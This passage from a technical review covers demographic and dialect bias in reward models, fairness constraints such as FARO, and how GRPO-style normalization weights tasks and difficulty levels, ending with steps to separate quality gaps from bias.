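| Statement on the better answer | Statement on the worse answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Woman | −18.0 |
| Man | Woman | −9.2 |
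| Woman | Man | +5.8 |
| Woman | Woman | −0.1 |

The largest change combines the effect of gender with the effect of including any personal introduction, which this model favored regardless of gender. In the two middle rows, which isolate gender, the effect is 6 to 9 points. This effect cancels almost completely when both answers have the same statement, as a prompt offset would.

This is bias, because nothing about the quality of the answer changed. The direction of the bias depends on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit favored women over men and usually Black people over white people. Those trained on HH-RLHF favored answers with no statement of identity, and tended to score "I am white." above "I am black.", though less consistently. The underlying language models had varied preferences before this training, and training on the same data made them similar. Kumar and colleagues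 acknowledge that the setup is artificial. The statements also describe the answer's apparent author, not the user.

As a remedy, they added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen statements and kept the original preference. This greatly reduced the changes in accuracy, with little loss of ordinary performance. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, but by less.

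Demir and colleagues moved the demographic cue to the prompt, where details about a user are more likely to appear. They sampled answers to pairs of prompts that call for the same response and kept only those with no demographic words to swap. A reward model from the Skywork family then scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. On average, the same answer scored 0.24 points higher under the white version than the Black one, and 0.24 points higher under the male version than the female one.

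| Prompt that produced the answer | Extra score under the white or male version |
|---|---|
| White | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.15 |
| Male | 0.38 |
| Female | 0.09 |

The average advantage is a prompt offset, so it cancels in GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but the differences between the rows don't cancel. Switching from the Black to the white version of a prompt gives answers written for the white version an extra 0.18 points over those written for the Black version. For gender, the figure is 0.29. These amounts are small (an advantage of 0.18 turns an even choice into about 54 to 46), but they reward a policy for answering the two groups differently.

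The policy did learn to do this. Demir and colleagues started with a small model trained on text with no references to people, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on pairs that call for the same response. The model became more helpful overall, but its treatment of race and gender became more unequal on two benchmarks. Their best remedy swaps the demographic words in one group's answers, scores both groups' answers under the same prompt, and penalizes a difference between the average scores. This slowed the growth of the bias but didn't stop it. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports a similar effect in image generation, where optimizing against reward models disproportionately sexualized female subjects and reinforced stereotypes.

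### African American Language

Dialect is harder to separate from content. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used two existing rule-based tools to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 non-programming preference pairs from RewardBench into African American Language. Speakers of the dialect had checked the tools' rules. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

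All 17 reward models tested chose the better answer less often after translation. The average drop was 4 points and the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. Both answers in a pair are in the same dialect, so a fixed penalty for dialect would cancel out, and the models must have become worse at judging the content. On the question about the PIN, one model correctly favored a refusal in mainstream English, but after translation it favored the answer that gave out a number.

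A loss of accuracy is better evidence of harm than a gap in average scores, because speakers of the dialect could get worse answers as a result. The translation is the weak point, however. Students who spoke the dialect rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from unnatural text rather than from dialect. Making equally unnatural changes to mainstream English would help test this.

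The evidence on score levels is weaker. All 17 models scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than its translation into African American Language. But Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets with mainstream equivalents. On these pairs, only six models clearly favored mainstream English, while nine favored African American Language. Tweets without prompts are unusual input for a reward model, so the models may still be biased, but this result suggests that part of the first one comes from the translation rules.

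When the prompt was in African American Language, every model still scored a reply in mainstream English higher than one translated into the dialect. Mire and colleagues see this as steering users toward mainstream English. Whether it is a bias depends on what speakers of the dialect want, and the paper cites a study in which speakers found a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

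### Whose choices a reward model predicts

A reward model can also serve some groups worse than others by predicting their preferences less accurately. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* using PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people around the world talked to language models, rated the responses and answered questions about themselves. For each pair of responses, the researchers checked whether a reward model's ranking matched the user's. The table shows the difference in agreement between the best-served and worst-served groups across nine reward models.

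| Attribute | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest group tends to grow with the number of groups, and small groups make it noisier. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Differences by ethnicity were significant for all nine models and differences by location for eight, but the test overstates the certainty because it treats many choices by the same person as independent.

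Li and colleagues suspect that too many of the people who label preference data come from certain regions. The groups want somewhat different things. Black participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalization. But participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group could have lower agreement because its topics led to pairs that were harder to rank.

Their repair method, FaRM, fine-tunes the reward model with a penalty that encourages equal treatment of responses associated with different groups. They had tested the models on representative responses from each group to controversial questions. Because these responses answer the same prompt, the penalty can change which one scores highest. That is reasonable when the groups disagree about values, but equal scores would be a mistake if one response gets a fact wrong.

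### FARO and its three constraints

FARO, which Choi and colleagues published in February 2026, builds fairness into the training of the reward model. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the response people preferred, $\sigma$ of the margin. The average for group $i$ is

$$q_i = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid S = i\,],$$

where $S$ is a sensitive attribute such as gender. The parity constraint picks one group as a reference and requires $|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i$ for each of the others. This is closer to equal accuracy than to equal reward, because it asks the model to predict every group's choices about equally well. It also has a better justification than reward parity, since people have an obvious interest in a model that understands their preferences as well as it understands other people's.

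Choi and colleagues call their conditional constraint counterfactual fairness, but it only compares people who share a legitimate attribute. Demir and colleagues instead use prompt swaps to test what the model would have done if the same person had belonged to another group.

The equalized-odds constraint compares the groups separately on pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly. The original criterion conditions on a true outcome in the world, such as whether someone repays a loan, whereas this one conditions on whether the model is right. Suppose the model is right about 90 percent of one group's pairs and 60 percent of another's, and in both groups $p$ averages 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The constraint holds exactly, despite the 30-point gap in accuracy. The parity constraint would detect the gap, because the overall averages of $p$ are 0.75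 for the first group and 0.60 for the second.

Training solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary preference loss and $C$ measures how far each gap exceeds its limit. The algorithm fits the reward model, raises the multiplier $\lambda$ for every constraint that the model still violates, and repeats. It uses probabilities instead of counting correct rankings because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives training no direction.

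Choi and colleagues trained on PRISM and tested on BBQ, a set of questions about people. Some of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown" and any other choice may reveal a stereotype. The table gives the bias score on those questions, where lower is better.

| Language model | Original | Parity | Equalized odds | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
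| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. But the baseline was the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so the training data could explain some of the improvement. Comparing the three constraints with each other is more informative, because they all used the same data. Equalized odds helped least with every model, as one might expect from its definition.

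For HolisticBias, whose prompts mention many kinds of people, the reward model chose among ten responses and another model rated their toxicity. With Gemma, the original reward model reduced toxicity to 71 percent of its usual level, the parity version to 46 percent, the conditional version to 36 percent and the equalized odds version to 19 percent. With the other two models, the constraints made little difference. However, lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean more equal treatment, because a model could become less toxic toward everyone while the gap between groups stayed the same.

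Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a fairer reward model leads to a policy at least as fair, apart from a small error term. The proof assumes that a smaller gap in the reward always produces a smaller gap in the policy, which isn't true in general. Suppose the starting policy gives the preferred answer odds of 1 to 1 in group A and 4 to 1 in group B. An ordinary reward model that multiplies the odds by 6 in A and 1.5 in B raises the probability of the preferred answer to 86 percent in both groups. A fairer one that multiplies the odds by 3 in both groups raises it to 75 percent in A and 92 percent in B.

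### When one group is harder to predict

Equal averages can also be the wrong target if people in one group agree with each other less. Suppose two equally large groups ask different questions. For each pair of answers, 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B choose the more popular one. A perfect reward model would predict these percentages. In group A, it would give a probability of 0.9 to the choices of 90 percent of people and 0.1 to those of the rest, an average of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. In group B, the average would be $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Because these averages differ, the model would violate FARO's parity constraint.

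The last two rows of the table show the predictions that fit the data best while making the averages equal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose the popular answer | 90% | 70% |
| Average probability given to actual choices, perfect model | 82% | 58% |
| Prediction for the popular answer under exact parity | 65% | 79% |
| Average probability given to actual choices under exact parity | 62% | 62% |

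Parity makes the reward model too uncertain about group A and too confident about group B. The model still scores the popular answer higher in both groups, so accuracy stays at 90 and 70 percent. But a policy trained on the changed margins would favor the majority preference too weakly in group A and too strongly in group B, at the expense of the 30 percent of group B who want something else. If members of group B have different tastes, they would gain more from a model that uses information about each user.

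The constraint is more useful when the model's errors cause the gap. Suppose 90 percent of group B also choose the popular answer, but the model has seen little data from them and predicts only 70 percent. Its average is then 66 percent for group B, compared with 82 percent for group A, and the gap is a real failure. Learning more about group B would close it. Cutting the prediction for group A from 90 to 70 percent would also close it. That would help nobody, but it may be easier when data from group B are scarce.

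A gap in agreement therefore means little without an estimate of how predictable each group's judgments are, for example from how often its members agree with each other about the same pair. Li and colleagues found gaps but did not estimate this. It would be hard to estimate in PRISM because people judged responses to their own prompts.

### Which findings show bias

| Finding | What stayed the same | What it shows |
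|---|---|---|
| Scores differ between research fields | The form of the request | A gap that topic or style could explain |
| A statement of identity changes an answer's score | The rest of the answer | Bias, in an artificial setting |
| Race or gender in the prompt changes an answer's score | The answer | Bias, only part of which affects GRPO |
| Accuracy drops for African American Language | The meaning, if the translation is faithful | Probably bias |
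| Translated answers score lower than mainstream ones | The meaning, if the translation is faithful | Unclear, since tweets give mixed results |
| Agreement differs between groups in PRISM | The reward model | A gap that prompts or consistency could explain |

The clearest findings come from changing a person's group while keeping the right answer the same. This is rarely possible with task categories. Changing a request for a recipe into a request for help with a crime also changes what a good answer is, so a difference in score between the two can't show bias in the same way.

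## Equalizing reward scales across tasks during training

Developers who train one policy on many tasks at once often put the rewards on a common scale. Their usual reason is practical: a task with larger rewards changes the policy's weights more, so it can crowd out the others. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) calls such normalization good practice in traditional reinforcement learning and recommends it for language models too. Rewards can differ between tasks for three reasons:

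- **Units.** One task may be pass or fail, while another uses F1, which combines the share of an answer's items that are right with the share of the right items that it includes. F1 can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.
- **Difficulty.** The policy may solve half of the problems in one task and 5 percent in another.
- **Importance.** A developer may double the reward for safety prompts because mistakes there do more harm.

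Equalizing the rewards removes differences in units, success rate, and intended weighting, but usually only the difference in units is an artifact. A low success rate reflects how well the policy performs the task, and someone doubled the safety reward on purpose.

A developer can correct only for differences in units by using each task's lowest and highest possible scores, if these are known in advance. *Manifold Bandits* subtracts the lowest possible score and divides by the range, so 60 out of 100 becomes 0.6, and a task that the policy usually fails keeps its low average. Developers have to apply any weights for task importance after this step, because the division would cancel weights applied earlier.

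*MedGRPO* (2025), a method for training models on medical videos, also adjusts for differences in difficulty. It gives median performance the same reward on every dataset and task, a rule it calls "median fairness". In its example, median scores of about 0.5 on an easy dataset and 0.12 on a hard one earn the same reward.

### What GRPO subtracts and divides

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage, a number that determines how much more or less likely training makes it. With $r_i$ for the reward of response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ for the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, the advantage is

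$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

GRPO subtracts the average reward across a prompt's responses, which removes any offset they share. That offset wouldn't have changed the best policy anyway. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes any multiplier, because doubling the rewards doubles both the numerator and the denominator. F1 scores therefore produce the same advantages whether they run to 1 or to 100, as they should. But doubling the safety reward to give safety more weight also leaves the advantages unchanged. A developer has to express importance in some other way, such as sampling more safety prompts or multiplying their advantages after the division.

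This step also mostly removes the equal medians that MedGRPO creates. MedGRPO's rescaling can still affect training because its nonlinear function changes the spacing between scores.

### How the division weights success rates

With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much an improvement counts at each success rate. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and write $\nabla p$ for the direction in which changing the weights raises $p$ fastest. If correct answers have advantage $b$ and wrong ones have advantage $a$, the average update is

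$$b\,\nabla p + a\,\nabla(1-p) = (b-a)\,\nabla p.$$

Without the division, $b = 1-p$ and $a = -p$, so $b-a = 1$ and an improvement counts the same at every success rate. In a large group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division gives

$$b - a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The division gives an improvement a weight of about 4.6 at a success rate of either 5 or 95 percent, compared with 2 at 50 percent. It therefore favors nearly solved problems as much as rarely solved ones.

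Even when rewards are divided by their standard deviation within each group, extreme prompts don't necessarily change the policy most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes a simple policy with one adjustable number per prompt, the log-odds of a correct answer. In this policy, a prompt answered correctly 50 percent of the time produces an update about five times as large as one at 5 percent without the division, and about twice as large with it. The average size of the advantages is also largest when a group splits evenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages, but that is true only of the rare answer in a group, such as one success among many failures.

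Small groups weaken the effect further. With eight answers per prompt and a success rate of 5 percent, all eight are wrong about two thirds of the time. Every reward then equals the average, so the prompt doesn't change the policy. Bay and Yearick's formula for finite groups implies weights of about 2.5 at 5 percent and 1.9 at 50 percent, which are much closer together than 4.6 and 2.

They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for one language model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent contribute 13.9 percent of the total update without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share was 14.3 percent without the division and 17.0 percent with it.

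### A bias, an objective or a step size

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra weight GRPO gives to easy and hard questions a difficulty bias. GRPO divides by a different standard deviation for each question, while other reinforcement learning methods often use one for the whole batch, which treats all its questions alike. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing by the length of each answer, which had weakened the penalty for long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO produced shorter wrong answers while maintaining reasoning performance, but the comparison removes both divisions at once, so it can't show how much the standard deviation mattered.

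The division can also be seen as a choice of objective. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, showed that GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$, since

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Raising a success rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.19 to this objective, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.10. Other training rules correspond to other objectives. The last three columns of the table give the weight of an improvement at each success rate.

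| Training rule | Objective | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| GRPO, advantages multiplied by $1-p$ | $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Learning only from correct answers, averaged for each prompt | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |

Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive the third rule, which favors hard problems without also favoring nearly solved ones. Davis and Recht (2025) derive the fourth in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They point out that a policy that solves every problem would be best under any of these objectives. The choice of objective matters when training stops early or when progress on one problem hinders progress on another. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the alternatives to the plain success rate, and expect the best choice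 to depend on the context.

"Bias" is therefore the right word only if the goal is the highest average success rate. A developer might reasonably care more about learning to solve a problem at all than about going from 50 to 55 percent. Extra weight on problems with success rates near 95 percent also makes sense where failures are serious, since going from 95 to 99 percent removes four fifths of them.

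Bay and Yearick tested the effect of the objective by simulating 6,000 prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. However, each simulated prompt had its own adjustable number, so progress on hard prompts couldn't hurt the others, as it can in a language model. The division also makes every update larger, so a higher learning rate without the division might have closed some of the gap.

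Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to choose step sizes. They prove that when a prompt's rewards vary little, its success rate changes smoothly as the weights change, so a larger step is safe. The benefit depends on prompts having different variances and interfering little with one another. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with separate division for each prompt than with no division or one division for the whole batch. With 7 billion parameters, the three methods did about equally well, so neither the bias nor the benefit appears to matter much at that size.

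In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit, which is nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues' concern. If the true success rate is 5 percent and one of eight answers is right, the group's average is 12.5 percent, which overstates the policy's ability. The correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap, giving 2.6 instead of 4.4. The error appears only when groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are left out, because the average across all groups is correct. Yang and colleagues use training history to give hard prompts more weight, which improved results on five mathematics benchmarks.

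### GoLongRL's nine kinds of reward

The debate so far concerns pass-or-fail problems, whose rewards share the same units. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models to work with long documents using nine kinds of reward, including exact match, F1, ranking quality and the overlap between a summary and a reference text. They found that neither keeping nor dropping GRPO's division suited such a mixture.

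Suppose half the answers to a pass-or-fail question are right, so each answer's reward is 0.5 above or below the average. On a search question, half the answers have an F1 of 0.55 and half have 0.65, so each reward is only 0.05 above or below the average. Without dividing by each question's standard deviation, the pass-or-fail question gets advantages ten times as large, and tasks like it can dominate training. Dividing makes all the advantages 1 or −1, but it also changes the relative weight of easy and hard questions within each task, which Lv and colleagues want to avoid. It can also make a trivial difference between two F1 scores count as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

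Their solution starts by dividing by one number for each task. With $s_u$ for the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $u$, and $n$ prompts in the task, this number is

$$s_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u s_u^2}.$$

All prompts in a task then have the same divisor, so differences in difficulty remain within a task but not between tasks. If two pass-or-fail tasks have success rates of 5 and 50 percent on every prompt, dividing by task gives them weights of 4.6 and 2, the same as GRPO. The method therefore weights tasks rather than prompts by difficulty, even when the tasks already use the same units.

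Lv and colleagues then add their own difficulty weight, $w = e^{0.5 - \hat{p}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is an estimate of the prompt's success rate. They multiply positive advantages by $w$ and divide negative ones by it. For a hard prompt, this strengthens the reward for the rare successes and weakens the penalty for the many failures. For an easy prompt, it weakens the reward for another correct answer and strengthens the penalty for a mistake.

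For pass-or-fail rewards, this largely restores the pattern that they wanted to remove. Using the formula for the average update, and leaving out the task's divisor, the weight of an improvement is

$$b - a = w(1-p) + \frac{p}{w}.$$

With large groups, this is about 1.5 at both 5 and 95 percent, compared with 1 at 50 percent. Easy prompts get extra weight because pushing the policy away from wrong answers also pushes it toward right ones. The effect is milder than in GRPO, where prompts at 5 or 95 percent count 2.3 times as much as those at 50 percent.

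Lv and colleagues measured the average size of the advantages in each task and divided the standard deviation of these nine averages by their mean. This ratio was 0.54 without any division, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with division by task, so dividing by task made the advantages more equal across tasks. The table shows the results of training a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Task division and difficulty weight |
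|---|---|---|
| CorpusQA | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| Frames | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| LongBench | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| DocMath | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| MRCR | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| Average | 62.2 | 63.0 |

The normalization raised the average score by 0.8 points, almost entirely because of CorpusQA, which tests reasoning across many documents. Scores on MRCR, a retrieval test, fell. Training with ordinary GRPO on the new dataset had already raised the average from 53.0 to 62.2, so the data mattered far more than the normalization. The gain also depends on how the method estimates difficulty. The best setting relies mostly on a prompt's own rewards and a little on the task's average. Using only one or the other gave average scores of 61.5 and 61.3, both below ordinary GRPO.

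Lv and colleagues compared only GRPO and the complete method in training, so the results don't show whether the task division or the difficulty weight helped. They also didn't include a run without any division, which would have tested whether high-variance tasks dominate training.

Even equal advantages don't give the tasks equal influence. Four of the nine tasks supply more than 90 percent of the examples, while ranking and summarization supply about 0.5 percent each. Lv and colleagues sample prompts in these proportions, which reflect how much good source material they could find. A task's influence therefore depends partly on how much data was available, which may not match the task's importance.

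### Normalizing by task in AgentRL

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, used a similar method to train agents on five multi-step tasks, such as querying databases and shopping online. For each task, they subtracted the mean advantage from each advantage and divided by the standard deviation, calculating both over all the tokens in the task's current batch. They sampled the five tasks about equally often. They say they normalized because tasks differ in difficulty, length and how efficiently the policy can learn from samples, so the policy can improve quickly on one task and hardly at all on another.

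AgentRL therefore equalizes real differences on purpose. This can be sensible because the aim is to keep the policy improving on every task, not to measure how well it does on each.

The full method had an average success rate of 65.0 percent in the ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Without cross-policy sampling, which mixes actions from current and older versions of the policy, the rate was 60.7 percent. The row for removing task normalization shows 59.4 percent, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that run also removed cross-policy sampling. Normalization added 5.6 points if the run removed only normalization, but just 1.3 points if it removed both, as the table's layout may suggest.

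A single model trained on all five tasks averaged 67.7 percent, almost matching the 67.8 percent from using the best of five specialized models for each task. The tasks evidently didn't interfere with each other much, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that AgentRL's method ignores differences between tasks in how much the policy is still exploring and how far its learning has progressed.

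### Larger gradients without larger gains

Some tasks may still influence the policy much more than others even when their rewards and advantages are equal. In reinforcement learning, the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training would make to the weights) depends on each response's advantage and on how strongly the response's probability reacts to a change in the weights. Normalizing rewards affects only the advantage.

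In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured gradients while training three small language models with GRPO. One training mixture combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions. The other contained three mathematics datasets, one of them simple arithmetic. They sampled the tasks equally often and used the same rewards for each (1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise). Reward units and sampling frequency therefore can't explain the gradient differences they found between tasks.

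With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared size of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics, and up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the other datasets. A 33-fold difference in squared size corresponds to a change in the weights about 5.7 times as large.

Larger gradients did not consistently mean that the policy was learning more. Programming had one of the smallest increases in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of training. Within a task, gradients tended to be larger when advantages were larger, but this relationship did not hold across tasks. Neither average reward nor the length of prompts or responses explained why gradients were larger for some tasks than others.

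Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often. This lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and raised it by 0.9 points in the other. Accuracy should have risen if a larger gradient meant there was more to learn. They conclude that gradient size isn't a reliable guide to how much a policy can gain from a task.

This experiment gives more influence to tasks that already had the most, so it doesn't show that equalizing the gradients would help. A direct test would reduce the weight of large-gradient tasks, but Wu and colleagues leave that to future work. Their measure of learning is also imperfect, because practice on one task can improve another when both share weights. Still, the results show that putting every task on the same reward scale, and even normalizing the advantages, doesn't ensure that each task has the same effect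 on the policy.

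## How to tell a quality difference from a bias

Suppose a reward model scores coding answers 0.8 points higher than poems on average. Experts who rate the same responses from 0 to 4 also rate the coding answers higher, but only by 0.2 points. To decide whether to correct the scores, the developer can work through the six steps in this section, which are ordered from least to most effort, and stop as soon as one gives a clear answer.

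### Step 1: Does the use compare categories?

If the reward model only picks the best of several answers to each prompt, it never compares a coding answer with a poem, so the reward gap between categories has no effect. The gap also has almost no effect in reinforcement learning on single replies.

The gap matters a great deal if the developer pools both kinds of response and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of each, and each kind's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top 30 percent of the pool would then include 43 percent of the coding answers and 17 percent of the poems. If the gap were 0.2, those shares would be 33 and 27 percent.

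This step can clear a reward model too easily. A preference that raises the scores of coding answers, such as one for headings, may also change which of two poems scores higher. Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly the score depends on a feature both across the whole pool and among answers to the same prompt. If the dependence is strong in the pool but weak within prompts, it will have little effect on policy training. Someone may also later filter data with a reward model that its developer built only for ranking.

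### Step 2: Did training determine the gap?

If the reward model learned only from preference pairs, its training did not penalize a wrong 0.8-point gap, although the score levels such models learn are often informative anyway. Training on absolute ratings penalizes a wrong gap, but the model also learns the raters' habits. This step therefore shows how much to trust the gap at first, but not whether it is correct.

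A developer who can afford it should train the reward model several times with different random seeds and compare the gap between categories. Some variation is normal, even in how the model orders answers to the same prompt, which training does determine. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that two training runs with the same settings ordered 15 to 19 percent of within-prompt pairs differently. If coding answers lead by 0.8 in one run and trail by 0.3 in the next, the gap is due to chance. If they lead by about 0.8 every time, the gap comes from something in the data or the base model, and it could reflect either quality or a consistent error.

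### Step 3: Do quality labels show the same gap?

The most direct test compares the gap in scores between two categories with the gap in expert ratings. Scores and ratings use different units, so the developer first needs to put them on a common scale, which they can do by measuring how much the rating rises, on average, with each extra point of score within each category. Suppose the categories differ by 0.8 points in score and 0.2 points in rating. If the rating rises by one point for each point of score, the expected rating gap is 0.8, which is 0.6 more than the actual gap. If the rating rises by only a quarter of a point, the expected gap is 0.2, and the difference in ratings accounts for the whole score gap.

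Researchers on educational testing have used this comparison since the 1960s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) describes how T. Anne Cleary studied whether tests were fair to Black and white students. Cleary fitted one line to predict a later result, such as college grades, from all students' test scores. A test is biased for a group if the line's predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low. In the coding case, with equal numbers of coding answers and poems, a shared line with a slope of one would overrate the coding answers by 0.3 and underrate the poems by 0.3.

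The comparison also needs enough labels. With 100 rated responses of each kind and a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent interval for the rating gap is wide, from about −0.08 to 0.48, but it excludes 0.8.

Even so, the 0.6 points left over don't prove that the reward model is biased, because the experts can be wrong too. Let $q$ be the true gap in quality, $m$ the amount by which the reward model overrates coding answers relative to poems, and $h$ the amount by which the experts do. Then

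$$q + m = 0.8, \qquad q + h = 0.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 0.6 + h.$$

| What the experts did | Their error $h$ | True gap $q$ | Reward model's bias $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated both kinds accurately | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rated code more strictly | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Overrated code, as the reward model does | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. The second could happen if programmers save the top rating for code that handles every unusual input, while poetry teachers give a 3 to any competent sonnet. The third could happen if tidy headings raise the experts' ratings as well as the reward model's scores.

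Such differences between raters can be large. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same rubric. Differences between the responses accounted for only 9 to 30 percent of the variation in individual ratings. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, and the researchers used interviews to trace this to incompatible clinical frameworks.

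Collecting more ratings from the same experts would narrow the interval but leave $h$ unchanged. Having the same people rate both categories would help more, as would giving both groups of experts a few of the same responses to see which group is stricter. The developer could also run the code against tests, though poems can't be checked this way.

### Step 4: Does the score change when quality doesn't?

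If two responses are equally good and differ only in some irrelevant feature, a difference between their scores is bias. Testing for this doesn't require anyone to decide how good a poem is compared with a program. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formal version. Write $T(z)$ for the prompt and response as they would have been if the feature, such as length, had the value $z$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

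$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

The second text is hard to produce, but machine translation offers an unusually clean case. Developers use quality-estimation metrics to score translations without a human reference, often to filter data. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these metrics react to length alone. They took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors, and built five passages from each document. The first was a sentence or two long, and each later one added the next segment.

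Every addition was correct, so quality should have stayed the same. But all six metrics scored the longest passages lower than the shortest ones in all ten languages. The average drop ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale, where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points. The translators may have missed more flaws in the longer passages, which might explain the smallest drops but hardly the largest.

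In this experiment, longer translations came from longer source texts, so the penalty resembles a prompt offset. It would distort a filter that pools many documents, but would not affect the choice between two translations of one text.

A second experiment tested that choice. A language model rephrased translations to produce a shorter and a longer version of each, and Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if two professional bilingual annotators independently judged the versions equally good. This left 1,759 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each metric preferred the shorter version. An unbiased metric would score 50.

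| Metric | Kind | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | Trained on human ratings | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| CometKiwi | Trained on human ratings | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| xCOMET-XL | Trained on human ratings | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted language model | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted language model | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted language model | 40.6 | 42.2 |

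Qwen3-8B had the largest penalty in the first experiment but almost no preference in the second. A scorer can therefore have a strong length bias across responses to different prompts and almost none across responses to the same prompt. This is why a developer needs to decide how the scores will be used (step 1) before choosing a test.

Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX's penalty for longer passages to its training data, which contained few long passages without errors. The penalty was no smaller in larger versions of the model. Training on errors per unit of length instead of total errors reduced the penalty, and agreement with human judgments stayed within 1.5 points of the original.

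The training data may have been correct, because longer texts usually contain more errors in total. Length is therefore useful evidence for a metric that can't detect every error, but a metric that uses it will underrate a long text with no errors. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that a reward model that fails step 4 may still have scores that are right on average.

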